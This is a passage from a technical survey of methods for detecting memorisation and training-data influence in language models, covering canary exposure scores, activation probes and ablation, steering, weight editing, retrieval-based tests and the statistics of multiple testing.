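| ChatGPT picks informative words | 448 | 38.8% | 88.8% |
| High surprisal | 448 | 17.0% | 89.5% |
| High surprisal, minus words that a small model guessed | 258 | 6.6% | 84.8% |

After fine-tuning, the model restored similar shares of the words under all three methods. Before fine-tuning, it guessed far fewer of the surprising words, so a correct answer on those is stronger evidence of the effect of training.

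The researchers also tested the probe on excerpts from popular books, using books published in 2023 as unseen text. For GPT-4, 82% of the excerpts that the high-surprisal probe flagged came from the popular books, compared with 57% for a probe that asked the model to continue each excerpt. The high-surprisal probe found 62% of the popular excerpts, and the continuation probe found 64%. With GPT-3.5, the high-surprisal probe found only 12%, so a negative result from a less capable model is weak evidence.

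These figures are less convincing than the GPQA test, because the two sets of books differ in more than their presence in the training data. A model that knows a famous novel from reviews and summaries may restore a character's name without having memorised the passage. The results on news articles were also weaker and based on few cases. The most precise version flagged about 20 of 200 articles for GPT-4. Fourteen were articles the *New York Times* had listed as memorised in its lawsuit, and six were CNN articles from after the model's training data ended.

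### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

Canaries allow more control than natural text because the experimenter decides what the secret is and how often it appears, but they can give misleading results if the model never needs to memorise them. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Unmasking the Secret Code* by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. In the canaries, the answer also had to include the customer's name and a four-digit reference code. In one version, the question contained the code, so the model could copy it. In another, the code was blacked out, so the model had to learn which code belonged to which customer.

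They then hid the code in every test prompt and ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possible codes by probability. The other 9,999 codes serve as decoys. The score is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the correct code)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, one ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.6, and one in the middle of the ranking, where chance would typically put it, has an exposure of 1. Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when the training questions had shown the code, but it reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 repetitions when the questions had not shown it.

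The model trained with visible codes could still write every code correctly when the question contained it. When the experimenters substituted a different code, the model wrote that one. It had learned to copy, so correct answers to the original questions would not have shown that it had memorised the codes. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore recommend testing each canary with its secret visible, hidden and replaced.

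A canary's score can also depend on the other canaries in the data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. The more frequent canaries may have taught the model the general task of recalling a code from a customer's details. A developer who plants canaries at many frequencies in one run could therefore underestimate how many repetitions a lone secret needs before the model memorises it.

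### A probe for an invented news report

Suppose that someone wants to measure how training on one news report affects a model's predictions of it. They invent two reports of the same length and structure:

- **Report A:** The ferry Maren Holt ran aground off Skarvik on Tuesday. Harbour master Odile Brandt said jellyfish had blocked the cooling system.
- **Report B:** The freighter Tolva Reach lost power off Hammerby on Thursday. Port captain Emil Varga said starlings had nested in the air intake.

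The researchers search the corpus to make sure neither story is already there, then toss a coin to decide which report to add. The other report is the decoy.

The critical words are the official's name and the animal. A small reference model that has trained on neither report confirms that they are hard to guess, and nothing earlier in the report reveals them. Suppose that they come to six tokens in each report. The experimenter measures the loss on these tokens before and after the training stage that includes A, giving the model all the preceding words of the report each time. For comparison, they also score the first ten tokens. With invented numbers, the results in nats per token might be:

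| Scored tokens | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, first ten | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Report B, first ten | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Report A, critical six | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Report B, critical six | 7.1 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

In the opening window, the loss fell equally for the report in the training data and the decoy, so there is no effect. On the critical tokens, it fell by 2.2 nats per token for the report and 0.5 for the decoy, a difference-in-differences of 1.7. Over six tokens this adds up to 10.2 nats, which makes the details about 27,000 times more probable than if the loss had fallen only as much as it did for the decoy.

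A probe of exact recall would still find nothing, because the joint probability of the details is only about 3 in 10 trillion.

Two further tests make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the experimenter starts the prompt at the second sentence of each report, to see whether the effect depends on the opening words. In the second, they put B's details, "Emil Varga" and "starlings", into A's text and measure the loss on them. If this loss falls as much as the loss on the true details, the model has learned that such reports contain unusual names and animals, but not which ones.

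One pair of reports is not enough, because the same training might have changed the model's loss on each report by a different amount for reasons unrelated to the coin toss. The experimenter would write many pairs and toss a coin for each. Nobody can do this for a real article already in a model's training data, so the decoy has to be a later article on a similar event or a copy of the original with altered details. A later article may mention people and events that were not in the training data, and altered details may fit the story less well, so either decoy could have a higher loss than the original even if the model had never trained on the original.

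## Reading memorisation from internal activations

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also examine the numbers it computes while making a prediction. For every token, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and the final total determines the probabilities for the next token. If memorised passages produce systematically different activations from other passages, a simple classifier can distinguish them before the model generates any text.

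### Linear probes and AUC

The usual classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The researcher collects activations from passages the language model has memorised and passages it has not, then fits the weights w and the constant b so that the memorised passages score higher. Fitting does not change the language model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The researcher then tests the probe on passages not used to fit it.

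AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised passage scores higher than a randomly chosen other passage. If three memorised passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the memorised passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A probe that scored passages at random would average 0.5. *Hubble* used the same measure to compare losses on planted and unplanted texts.

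*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports that probes with four directions had an AUC of 0.78 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 on Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models. With eight directions, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.93. Even the eight-direction Qwen probe therefore ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

They did not fit these directions to labelled passages. Instead, they compared the model with a reference model that had trained less on the same text, and marked the tokens to which the main model gave a higher probability. They then looked for a probe direction u and a steering direction v that maximise

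Σ (u · h)(g · v), summed over the marked tokens

Here g is the gradient of the marked tokens' average log-probability with respect to the activation h. The sum is large if activations have a large component along u where moving them against v would most reduce that log-probability. To stop u from responding to everything, they fixed its average squared response on the unmarked tokens. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then gives the best pairs of directions without further training.

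Zhang, Shang and Li recalculated the directions from random subsets of the data. The average cosine similarity between subsets was 0.999 for the probe direction and 0.943 for the steering direction, where 1 means identical. They caution that stability alone does not establish a causal memorisation subspace, a set of directions that the model uses to recall text. A probe that only recognised legal language could be just as stable.

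### What a probe may detect instead

A probe can separate memorised passages from others without detecting memorisation. If most of the memorised passages are software licences and most of the others are news reports, it can tell them apart by genre. Memorised passages may also contain more frequent words, or be so fluent and formulaic that any model would predict them well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise.

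Zhang, Shang and Li tested whether fluent text could be mistaken for memorised text by including predictable text that the model had not trained on. At a threshold that caught 90% of the trained text, the model's confidence alone wrongly flagged 16.5% of the untrained text, while the comparison with the reference model flagged none. However, this tests only the signal used to find the directions. The activation probe was much less selective in later experiments. In Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, one version of the probe crossed its threshold at least once in 97% of memorised sequences and 78% of the others.

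In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) controlled for genre by pairing each memorised text with a rewrite in the same style. For example, the MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They put 24 neutral openings in front of each text and recorded the activation at the last token. They fitted a probe on all but one of the pairs and tested it on the remaining pair, so it could not succeed by recognising one particular text.

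To see how easily a probe could separate any two texts of this kind, they rewrote each text a second time and repeated the test with the two rewrites. Their measure is the accuracy in separating memorised texts from controls minus the accuracy in separating the two rewrites. For seven texts and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this difference averaged 0.32 across the six layers and peaked at 0.64 after the fourth.

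Their other controls gave mixed results:

| Possible confound | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's design | The same network with random parameters | Average gap of 0.19, but −0.04 after the last layer, compared with 0.24 in the trained model |
| Legal style | 19 legal passages that GPT-2 Medium had not memorised | The probe classified 15% as memorised |
| Vocabulary | Continuations with the same opening and a matched mix of tokens | Accuracy of 0.59 to 0.73 |
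| Hand-written controls | 30 memorised texts and controls, all from Pythia's training corpus | Accuracy of 0.97, with a gap of 0.41 |

More than half of the average gap also appears in the untrained random network, so the later layers provide better evidence. Accuracy is also much lower with matched vocabulary than in the main test.

Fluency is also still a problem, because the memorised texts are natural originals and the controls are awkward rewrites. Comparing two awkward rewrites does not correct for that. Using the 30 texts from the training corpus avoids rewrites, but the model correctly predicted 98% of their tokens and only 35% of the controls' tokens. The probe may therefore have detected how predictable a text was. It did not detect whether the model had trained on the text, since the controls came from the same corpus.

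A probe for one kind of memorised text may miss another. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned the Pythia model until it predicted a planted secret almost perfectly, but a probe fitted to texts memorised in pretraining detected the secret no better than chance in nearly every layer. Developers who calibrate a probe on planted secrets, known as canaries, should not assume that it will work on ordinary training text.

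### Removing the probe's direction

If the model uses the direction that a probe has found, removing that direction should make recall worse. This kind of test is called ablation. With ŵ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

For example, if h is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). The probe can no longer distinguish passages by their position along ŵ, but the rest of the activation is unchanged.

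Rupa and Andy did this after the fourth layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the loss on the seven memorised texts rose by only 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token. The correct tokens therefore lost between 5% and 11% of their probability on average, and the model still recited the texts. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe uses can be separated from whatever produces the recitation.

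The experiment supports this for one direction at one layer, but it does not rule out a role for that direction. Loss rose by 0.025 nats on other text and by two to five times as much on the memorised texts. Over 50 tokens, a rise of 0.116 nats per token makes a passage about 330 times less probable. Rupa and Andy did not remove a random direction for comparison, which would have shown whether an effect of this size is unusual. The gap also partly recovered by the sixth layer, so later layers could still get the information from elsewhere in the activation, and the model may have used it.

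A small network trained to memorise nine secrets gave the opposite result, in which recall disappeared but the probe still worked. A weight-editing method called MEMIT reduced the probability of the secrets from 0.98 to below 0.0001, yet a newly fitted probe still separated memorised from control prompts perfectly. Training the network to imitate another that had never memorised the secrets also nearly eliminated recall, but the probe's best accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.66 on the imitated network.

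Low accuracy can also be misleading. Rupa and Andy trained the Pythia model to make memorised and control texts look alike along the probe's direction. A new probe then classified every held-out text wrongly, an accuracy of 0. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so this result does not show complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. With so few texts, even a useless probe will often score well above 0.5 on this measure, so scores should be compared with those from shuffled labels.

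### Why readable information may go unused

A later layer multiplies an activation by its own weights W. If Wŵ is close to zero, removing ŵ from the activation hardly changes what that layer computes, however well ŵ separates memorised passages from others. The information along ŵ may be a by-product of earlier processing. For instance, a familiar opening could produce a recognisable activation while the model retrieves the next words through other directions.

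*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same separation in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for the objects, but those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations affected the answer, although the probe could read little from them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar test of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experimenters split the activations into features and ranked them by how important they were to the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

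An equivalent test for memorisation would remove the probe's direction at every layer where the information can be read. If the model relies on that information, this should reduce recall much more than removing random directions does, and should barely change predictions of other text. A second test would insert the information when the model is about to depart from a memorised passage, to see whether the model returns to it.

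Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to both block and induce recall in GPT-Neo-125M. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another. For example, the model had memorised a Wikipedia entry in which the words "is a Polish weightlifter" end a sentence, but the model's own continuation of those words was "who competed". The researchers took activations from the "who competed" version and inserted them into the memorised version at 141 of the connections between the model's components, or 0.43% of the total. The share of cases in which the model chose the memorised next token fell from 97% to 12%. Patching random sets of connections had almost no effect.

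Inducing recall was harder than blocking it. On pages from Common Crawl, a large web archive, patching in activations from memorised text raised the share only from 5% to 24%. The blocking result is less conclusive because the two versions ended in different words. Patching may have made the model continue the other sentence without disturbing its memory of the first. Setting the same connections to zero or to average values did not reproduce the effect, which adds to this doubt.

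### Steering away from memorised text

Zhang, Shang and Li used their two directions to suppress recall during generation. In the basic version, whenever the size of u · h exceeds a threshold, the program changes the activation to:

h′ = h − β(u · h)v

The constant β sets the strength. The table gives results for Pythia and for Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned for the study on maths problems and, in two cases, also on invented customer records. The Qwen results use a strength of 10, and the Pythia losses are converted from perplexities.

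| Model and text | Reproduced before | Reproduced after | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, pretraining text | 53% | 7% | Test loss rose from 3.08 to 3.34 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B, pretraining text | 89% | 7% | Test loss rose from 2.97 to 3.37 nats |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths answers (one run) | 88% | 25% | Maths accuracy fell from 59% to 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records with 3 copies | 77% | 1% | Maths accuracy fell from 61% to 22% |
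| Qwen2.5-7B, records with 8 copies | 100% | 84% | Maths accuracy fell from 60% to 47% |

Steering clearly reduced recall, but it often had serious side effects and left some of the memorised content in place. At low steering strength, exact reproduction in Pythia-2.8B fell from 54% to 25%, while the share of outputs close in meaning to the original but not identical rose from 31% to 36%.

These results do not establish that the model uses the probe direction to recall text. The program moves the activation along v, which Zhang, Shang and Li chose because moving along it makes the marked tokens less probable. They also tried directions calculated from randomly chosen tokens. In a small language model that reproduced all of its test passages, the random-token directions cut reproduction from 100% to 31%, while directions calculated from the marked tokens cut it to 0%. About two thirds of the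 reduction therefore did not depend on choosing the right tokens.

### Editing components and weights

Other researchers change the model itself. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They searched for heads that GPT-2-XL could lose without predicting WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, any worse. For comparison, they switched off the same number at random:

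| Heads switched off | Memorised passages reproduced | Loss on WikiText, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,540 | 2.31 |
| 729 of 1,200, selected | 473 | 2.21 |
| 729 of 1,200, random | 330 | 4.99 |

Random removal lowered recall more than removing the selected heads did, but it did so by ruining the model. Researchers who report a fall in recall therefore also need to report how the model's performance on ordinary text changed. The search for heads never used memorised passages, so the selected heads are not specific to memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that memorised text produced more sharply focused attention and that pruning reduced this, but they describe their evidence for this mechanism as correlational.

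Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited weights in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They split the weights into components using K-FAC, the curvature approximation also used in influence estimates. Components that many texts share have high average curvature. Those that matter for only a few passages differ from text to text, so their average curvature is low. The researchers removed these low-curvature components.

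Exact recall of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while loss on other text rose by about 0.18 nats per token. Recall of a separate set of memorised historical quotations fell to 16%, compared with 60% under an earlier method that uses examples of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove.

The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model therefore used the removed components for more than reciting text.

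Edits to different parts of a model can stop it from reciting memorised text. Merullo and colleagues changed layers 23 to 25, while Eichin and colleagues altered a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers, to suppress memorised sequences in Pythia. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found a different set of removable heads when they used another benchmark, and switching those off also reduced recall. Reciting a passage requires many components to work together, so a successful edit shows that the edited part was needed, but not that the passage was stored there. In Rupa and Andy's small network, editing one attention head almost eliminated recall of a secret, but a single training step on the secret restored recall.

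## Separating memory from common phrasing and from the prompt

A model can predict a passage well because it remembers the passage, because the passage follows patterns common in other text, or because the prompt contains the words. Few researchers can retrain a model to tell these explanations apart, so they need methods that take less compute.

### One sentence, three explanations

Take the sentence "Divers will resume the search at first light." Suppose that a prompt contains a police press release that includes this sentence, followed by the sentence's first five words. Three models each have an average loss of 0.1 nats per token on "at first light", so they typically give each correct token a probability of about 0.9. Changing the prompt can show that they do so for different reasons. With invented numbers, the losses might be:

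| Reason for the low loss | Press release and opening | Opening only | Unrelated opening ("The climbers will set out") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| A phrase common in other reports | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The press release | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In a real model, more than one of these explanations can be true at once. A low loss without the press release then shows that the model can predict the text without it, but the model may still use the press release when it is present.

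"Repeat after me" prompts are the extreme case of supplying the text in the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave them to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 other passages at essentially the same rate. They also tested a less obvious case, an earlier method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text. The search succeeded both for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training data ended. A prompt tailored to a text can therefore supply much of the information needed to produce it.

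### The same sentence in two models

Common phrasing is harder to rule out because it cannot be deleted from the prompt. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) kept the wording fixed by comparing two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on the same 747 sentences from six classic novels. Both training corpora are public and searchable, and they contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. If the number of copies affects loss, a sentence should have a relatively lower loss in the model that trained on more copies of it.

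The effect was in the expected direction but tiny. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair and −0.07 for the larger pair. The number of copies therefore explained less than 1% of the variation, and only the correlation for the 7-billion-parameter pair was statistically significant. The search counted only exact copies, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

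Nik Khah also replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym. The original had a lower loss than the edited version in more than 90% of pairs, typically by about 0.4 nats per token. This is most likely because the author's word usually fits better than its replacement, not because the models memorised the sentences, so edited text makes a poor decoy. In the two smaller OLMo 2 models, the gap was about the same for sentences with fewer than ten copies and sentences with hundreds. In the largest model it rose from 0.33 to 0.57 nats, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

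For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the gap instead grew from 0.55 nats in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest, which is more consistent with memorisation.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a stricter baseline for what a model can learn about a string from other text. The usual counterfactual comparison uses a model trained without the string for the same length of time. Under the paper's criterion, called contextual memorisation, a string counts as memorised only when its loss falls below the lowest loss on that string that a model trained without it reaches at any point in training.

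### The prior-aware metric

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. It compares a continuation's probability after its true opening with its probability in general. A model has memorised the continuation s of an opening p if both of these conditions hold:

P(s | p) > m

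P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to write the continuation. Tiwari and colleagues set m to 0.01 for names of four tokens and 0.0001 for passages of 50 tokens. To estimate P(s), they put each of 5,000 random passages from the training data in front of the continuation and average the resulting probabilities of the continuation.

Suppose that a well-known name and an obscure one each have a probability of 0.2 after their true openings. If their average probabilities after random passages are 0.001 and 0.0000001, dividing 0.2 by these averages gives ratios of 200 for the well-known name and 2 million for the obscure one. The higher ratio means that the obscure name's probability depends far more on its particular opening.

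The threshold n is the average ratio for a few stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", each split into an opening and a continuation. Tiwari and colleagues recalculated it for every model.

They first checked the ratio against retraining. They trained small GPT-2 models on WikiText and chose 50 passages ending in names, ranging from the common "United States of America" to "Starlicide", which occurred once. For each passage, they trained another model on data without that combination of opening and name. The correlation between the ratio and the effect of removal was 0.71, which is good enough for a rough ranking but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

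Tiwari and colleagues then applied the metric to OPT and Llama, two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. This share was highest for names. In a separate set of 1,000 sequences that each occurred only once in the training corpus, the share was about 40%. They conclude that earlier measures wrongly counted many common continuations as memorised.

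This is convincing for names such as those of countries and politicians, but the percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Even a stock phrase can have a high ratio, because "Please let me know if" makes "you have any questions" much more probable than a random passage does. A sequence therefore fails the test when its link to its opening is no stronger than a stock phrase's, and the model may still have memorised it. Among 50-token passages, only 4 to 29 counted as memorised across a wide range of thresholds.

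A high ratio can be misleading too. "Five, six, seven, eight" is far more likely after "one, two, three, four" than after a random passage, but a model can continue the series without remembering any particular document. Some high-scoring passages were boilerplate that many websites copy, such as a shop's refund terms, so their high ratios cannot be attributed to any one document.

The published scores are also hard to interpret. "Leon Jaworski" scores 3.0 after an opening that ends in "special prosecutor". Taken literally, this would mean the model is a third as likely to write the name after random web text, which is implausible. The scores may be averages per token.

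### Scoring each token of a reasoning chain

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, look for common patterns at the level of single tokens. They study chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. One wrong number early in a chain can spoil everything after it. Their method, STIM, gives each token three scores:

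- **Local** uses the words immediately before the token. It takes the longest run of them that occurs in the training corpus followed by that token.
- **Mid-range** uses the five most influential tokens in the relevant part of the answer so far.
- **Long-range** uses the five most influential tokens in the question.

A separate method, which alters the context and observes how the prediction changes, identifies the influential tokens. STIM then calculates each score in three steps:

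1. List the 20 tokens that the model considers most probable at that position.
2. Count how often each of them occurs in the corpus together with the chosen context.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the 20 probabilities and the 20 counts.

A score of 1 means that the model ranks the candidates exactly as the corpus does, and a score near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. For example, if there are only four candidates and the model's order of preference after "appearing" is 5, 4, 6, 3, while the corpus order is 4, 5, 6, 3, the correlation is 0.8.

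In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the error to the words just before the number.

They tested OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model on four kinds of task. Each also had a less familiar version, for example with binary numbers, rarer fruits or unusual capitalisation. One model identified the first faulty step in each failed chain, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. The table shows how often the local score was the highest of the three for those tokens:

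| Task | Familiar version | Less familiar version |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 67% | 47% |
| Formulas | 52% | 44% |
| Counting | 52% | 66% |
| Capitalisation | 65% | 65% |

High scores also helped locate errors. The token with the highest score in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. But correct steps tended to have higher scores than faulty ones on the familiar tasks and lower scores on the less familiar tasks, so a high score is not by itself a sign of error. Li and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model and got similar results.

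These correlations do not show that the frequent phrase caused the error. Small numbers are common in most contexts, so the model may prefer "5" for reasons unrelated to the phrase "appearing 5". It may also have miscounted and then chosen a number that happened to be common. One could test whether the phrase is the cause by training a model on a corpus without it and seeing whether the error disappears.

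The label "dominant source" is also too strong, because it goes to the highest of the three scores, however weak that score is. The highest would average about 0.19 even if probabilities and counts were unrelated and the three scores were independent. Li and colleagues report the shares in the table only for wrong tokens, so the local score may be the highest just as often for correct ones.

Even a causal link would not show that the model had retained a specific text. STIM measures how closely a model's preferences follow word frequencies, and a model that has learned common phrasing would be expected to follow them. The frequencies may also come from the wrong corpus. Li and colleagues searched the Dolma 1.7 corpus, while Nik Khah says OLMo 2 was pretrained on OLMo-mix-1124.

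### Comparing answers with and without retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. This is meant to base answers on current sources, but the model may answer from memory instead. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) try to detect this in *RePCS* by running the model twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with only the question.

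They measure the difference between the two sets of token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Z = Σ P_with × log(P_with / P_without)

For example, suppose the possible answers are "open" and "closed". If the passages raise the probability of "open" from 0.2 to 0.9, the divergence is 1.15 nats. If the passages change nothing, the divergence is 0. RePCS treats a low divergence as a sign that the answer came from memory. The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its parameters.

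To choose a threshold, Le and colleagues calculate Z for 500 "clean" questions, which the model should be unable to answer without the passages. They set the threshold at the 5th percentile of these values, so it will mistakenly flag about 5% of similar clean questions.

The method also assumes an influence gap, meaning that the average divergence is higher for clean questions than for memorised ones. Le and colleagues illustrate the gap with simulated scores. They also offer a mathematical argument, in which the answer with passages is a mixture:

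P_with = (1 − η) P_without + ηQ

Here Q is the answer the model would give from the passages alone, and η is their weight. The paper gives an upper bound on the divergence of η²/(2(1 − η)), or about 0.006 nats for a weight of 0.1. This bound does not hold in general. If an answer has a probability of 0.001 without the passages and 1 from the passages alone, a weight of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.37 nats.

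The experimental results are better than the proof. On 10,000 questions about wireless networks, RePCS had an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best of three other methods. However, a threshold loose enough to detect 95% of the supposedly memorised answers also flagged 35.8% of the clean questions.

The labels are a more serious problem. Le and colleagues labelled a question as memorised if its answer was in a fixed database, and as clean if it required newly added network data, but they did not show that the database was in the models' training data. The result is therefore evidence that RePCS can detect whether retrieval added new information, but not that the remaining answers came from memory.

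### When retrieval only confirms the answer

Suppose someone asks, "A ferry leaves at 14:10 and the crossing takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The model can work out the answer, 14:45, even if nothing about this ferry was in its training data. A retrieved timetable gives the same time and raises the answer's probability from 0.97 to 0.98. If the remaining probability belongs to one other answer, the divergence is only 0.002 nats. It is this low because the timetable was redundant, but RePCS would almost certainly report memorisation.

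A high divergence can be just as misleading. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When given true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The passages and the instruction changed the output completely, although retrieval supplied nothing useful.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly which source a model uses. They take a fact, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false version, and ask again. If the model gives the false version, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, they count the answer as coming from memory. One model said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited passages that now gave the year as 1866. But the same model followed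 an edited passage when it dated the first iPhone to 1967.

Of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify, this test attributed between 1.2% and 15.7% to memory across six models. They then checked whether comparing the model's predictions with and without passages could identify these claims. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the AUC was 0.812 for facts that the model could not produce without the passages, but only 0.651 for facts that it could. Of the 220 claims in the second group, 191 followed the edited passages. A model can therefore take an answer from the prompt even when it could produce one without the passages, and RePCS cannot recognise this case.

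The editing test partly measures whether a model rejects implausible information. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the same model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test also left the original dates in the passages' titles, which more than doubled this model's apparent rate of answering from memory.

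Editing the passages doesn't separate memory from inference either. If the edited timetable listed the arrival time as 14:55, a model that correctly calculated 14:45 would seem to be answering from memory. Changing the question as well would help. If the departure time moves to 14:20, a model that calculates the arrival time should answer 14:55, while one that only remembers the old timetable should still answer 14:45.

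## How much evidence is enough

A score is evidence of memorisation or influence only if an unrelated text would rarely score as high. To judge a score, researchers need to know how unrelated texts score, how many texts were tested, and how small an effect the test could have detected.

### From a score to a verdict

The scores of texts that cannot have had the effect form the null distribution. In a test for memorisation, these are texts that resemble the tested one but were not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues call them controls and use N of them to calculate a p-value:

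p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested text) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the tested text, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Suppose the tested text was not in the training data either, and the experimenter chose it in the same way as the controls. It is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of landing in the top five. A researcher who claims memorisation whenever p is 0.005 or less will therefore wrongly claim it for about 0.5% of such texts, which is the false-positive rate.

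The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the null distribution, but p can never fall below 1/(N + 1). With 5,000 controls the minimum is 0.02%, so a stricter threshold requires more controls. The nominal false-positive rate is an average over the sets of controls the experimenter might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the true rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of those sets.

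Some thresholds are less formal. Zhang and colleagues inspected examples and saw no relation between news articles when the influence was below 0.02. Because this threshold comes from inspecting examples, its false-positive rate is unknown.

If a text passes the test with controls, the model predicts it better than comparable unseen text. This is evidence that the model retained the text or a near-duplicate, but not that the text affected any other output. Testing for such an effect would require a null distribution of influence scores, for example from texts outside the training data.

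### Testing 10,000 texts against one output

Suppose someone looks for the sources of one output by testing 10,000 training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If none of the texts influenced the output, the test would still flag about 100. If 20 did influence it and the test detected 80% of those, it would flag 16 real sources and about 100 false ones, so only about 14% of the flagged texts would be real sources.

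The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of one or more false hits across 10,000 texts below 5%, a text should count as a hit only if its p-value is at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. With the formula above, reaching that threshold takes 199,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that their 5,000 controls would be enough to correct for only 250 texts.

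The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

r-th smallest p-value ≤ r × 0.05 / 10,000

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest number r for which the r smallest p-values are all at most r times the Bonferroni limit. The texts with those p-values count as hits, and on average at most 5% of the hits are false. The Bonferroni limit here is 0.000005, so the limit for 16 hits is 0.00008. If all 16 texts scored higher than every control, 12,499 controls would be enough.

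The choice between the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections depends on how serious an error would be. Bonferroni suits an accusation that one particular text was the source of an output, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of candidates that someone will then check, for example by retraining the model.

### What a negative result can rule out

Stricter thresholds make real effects harder to find. For a single test with a 5% false-positive rate, the minimum detectable effect is approximately:

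minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

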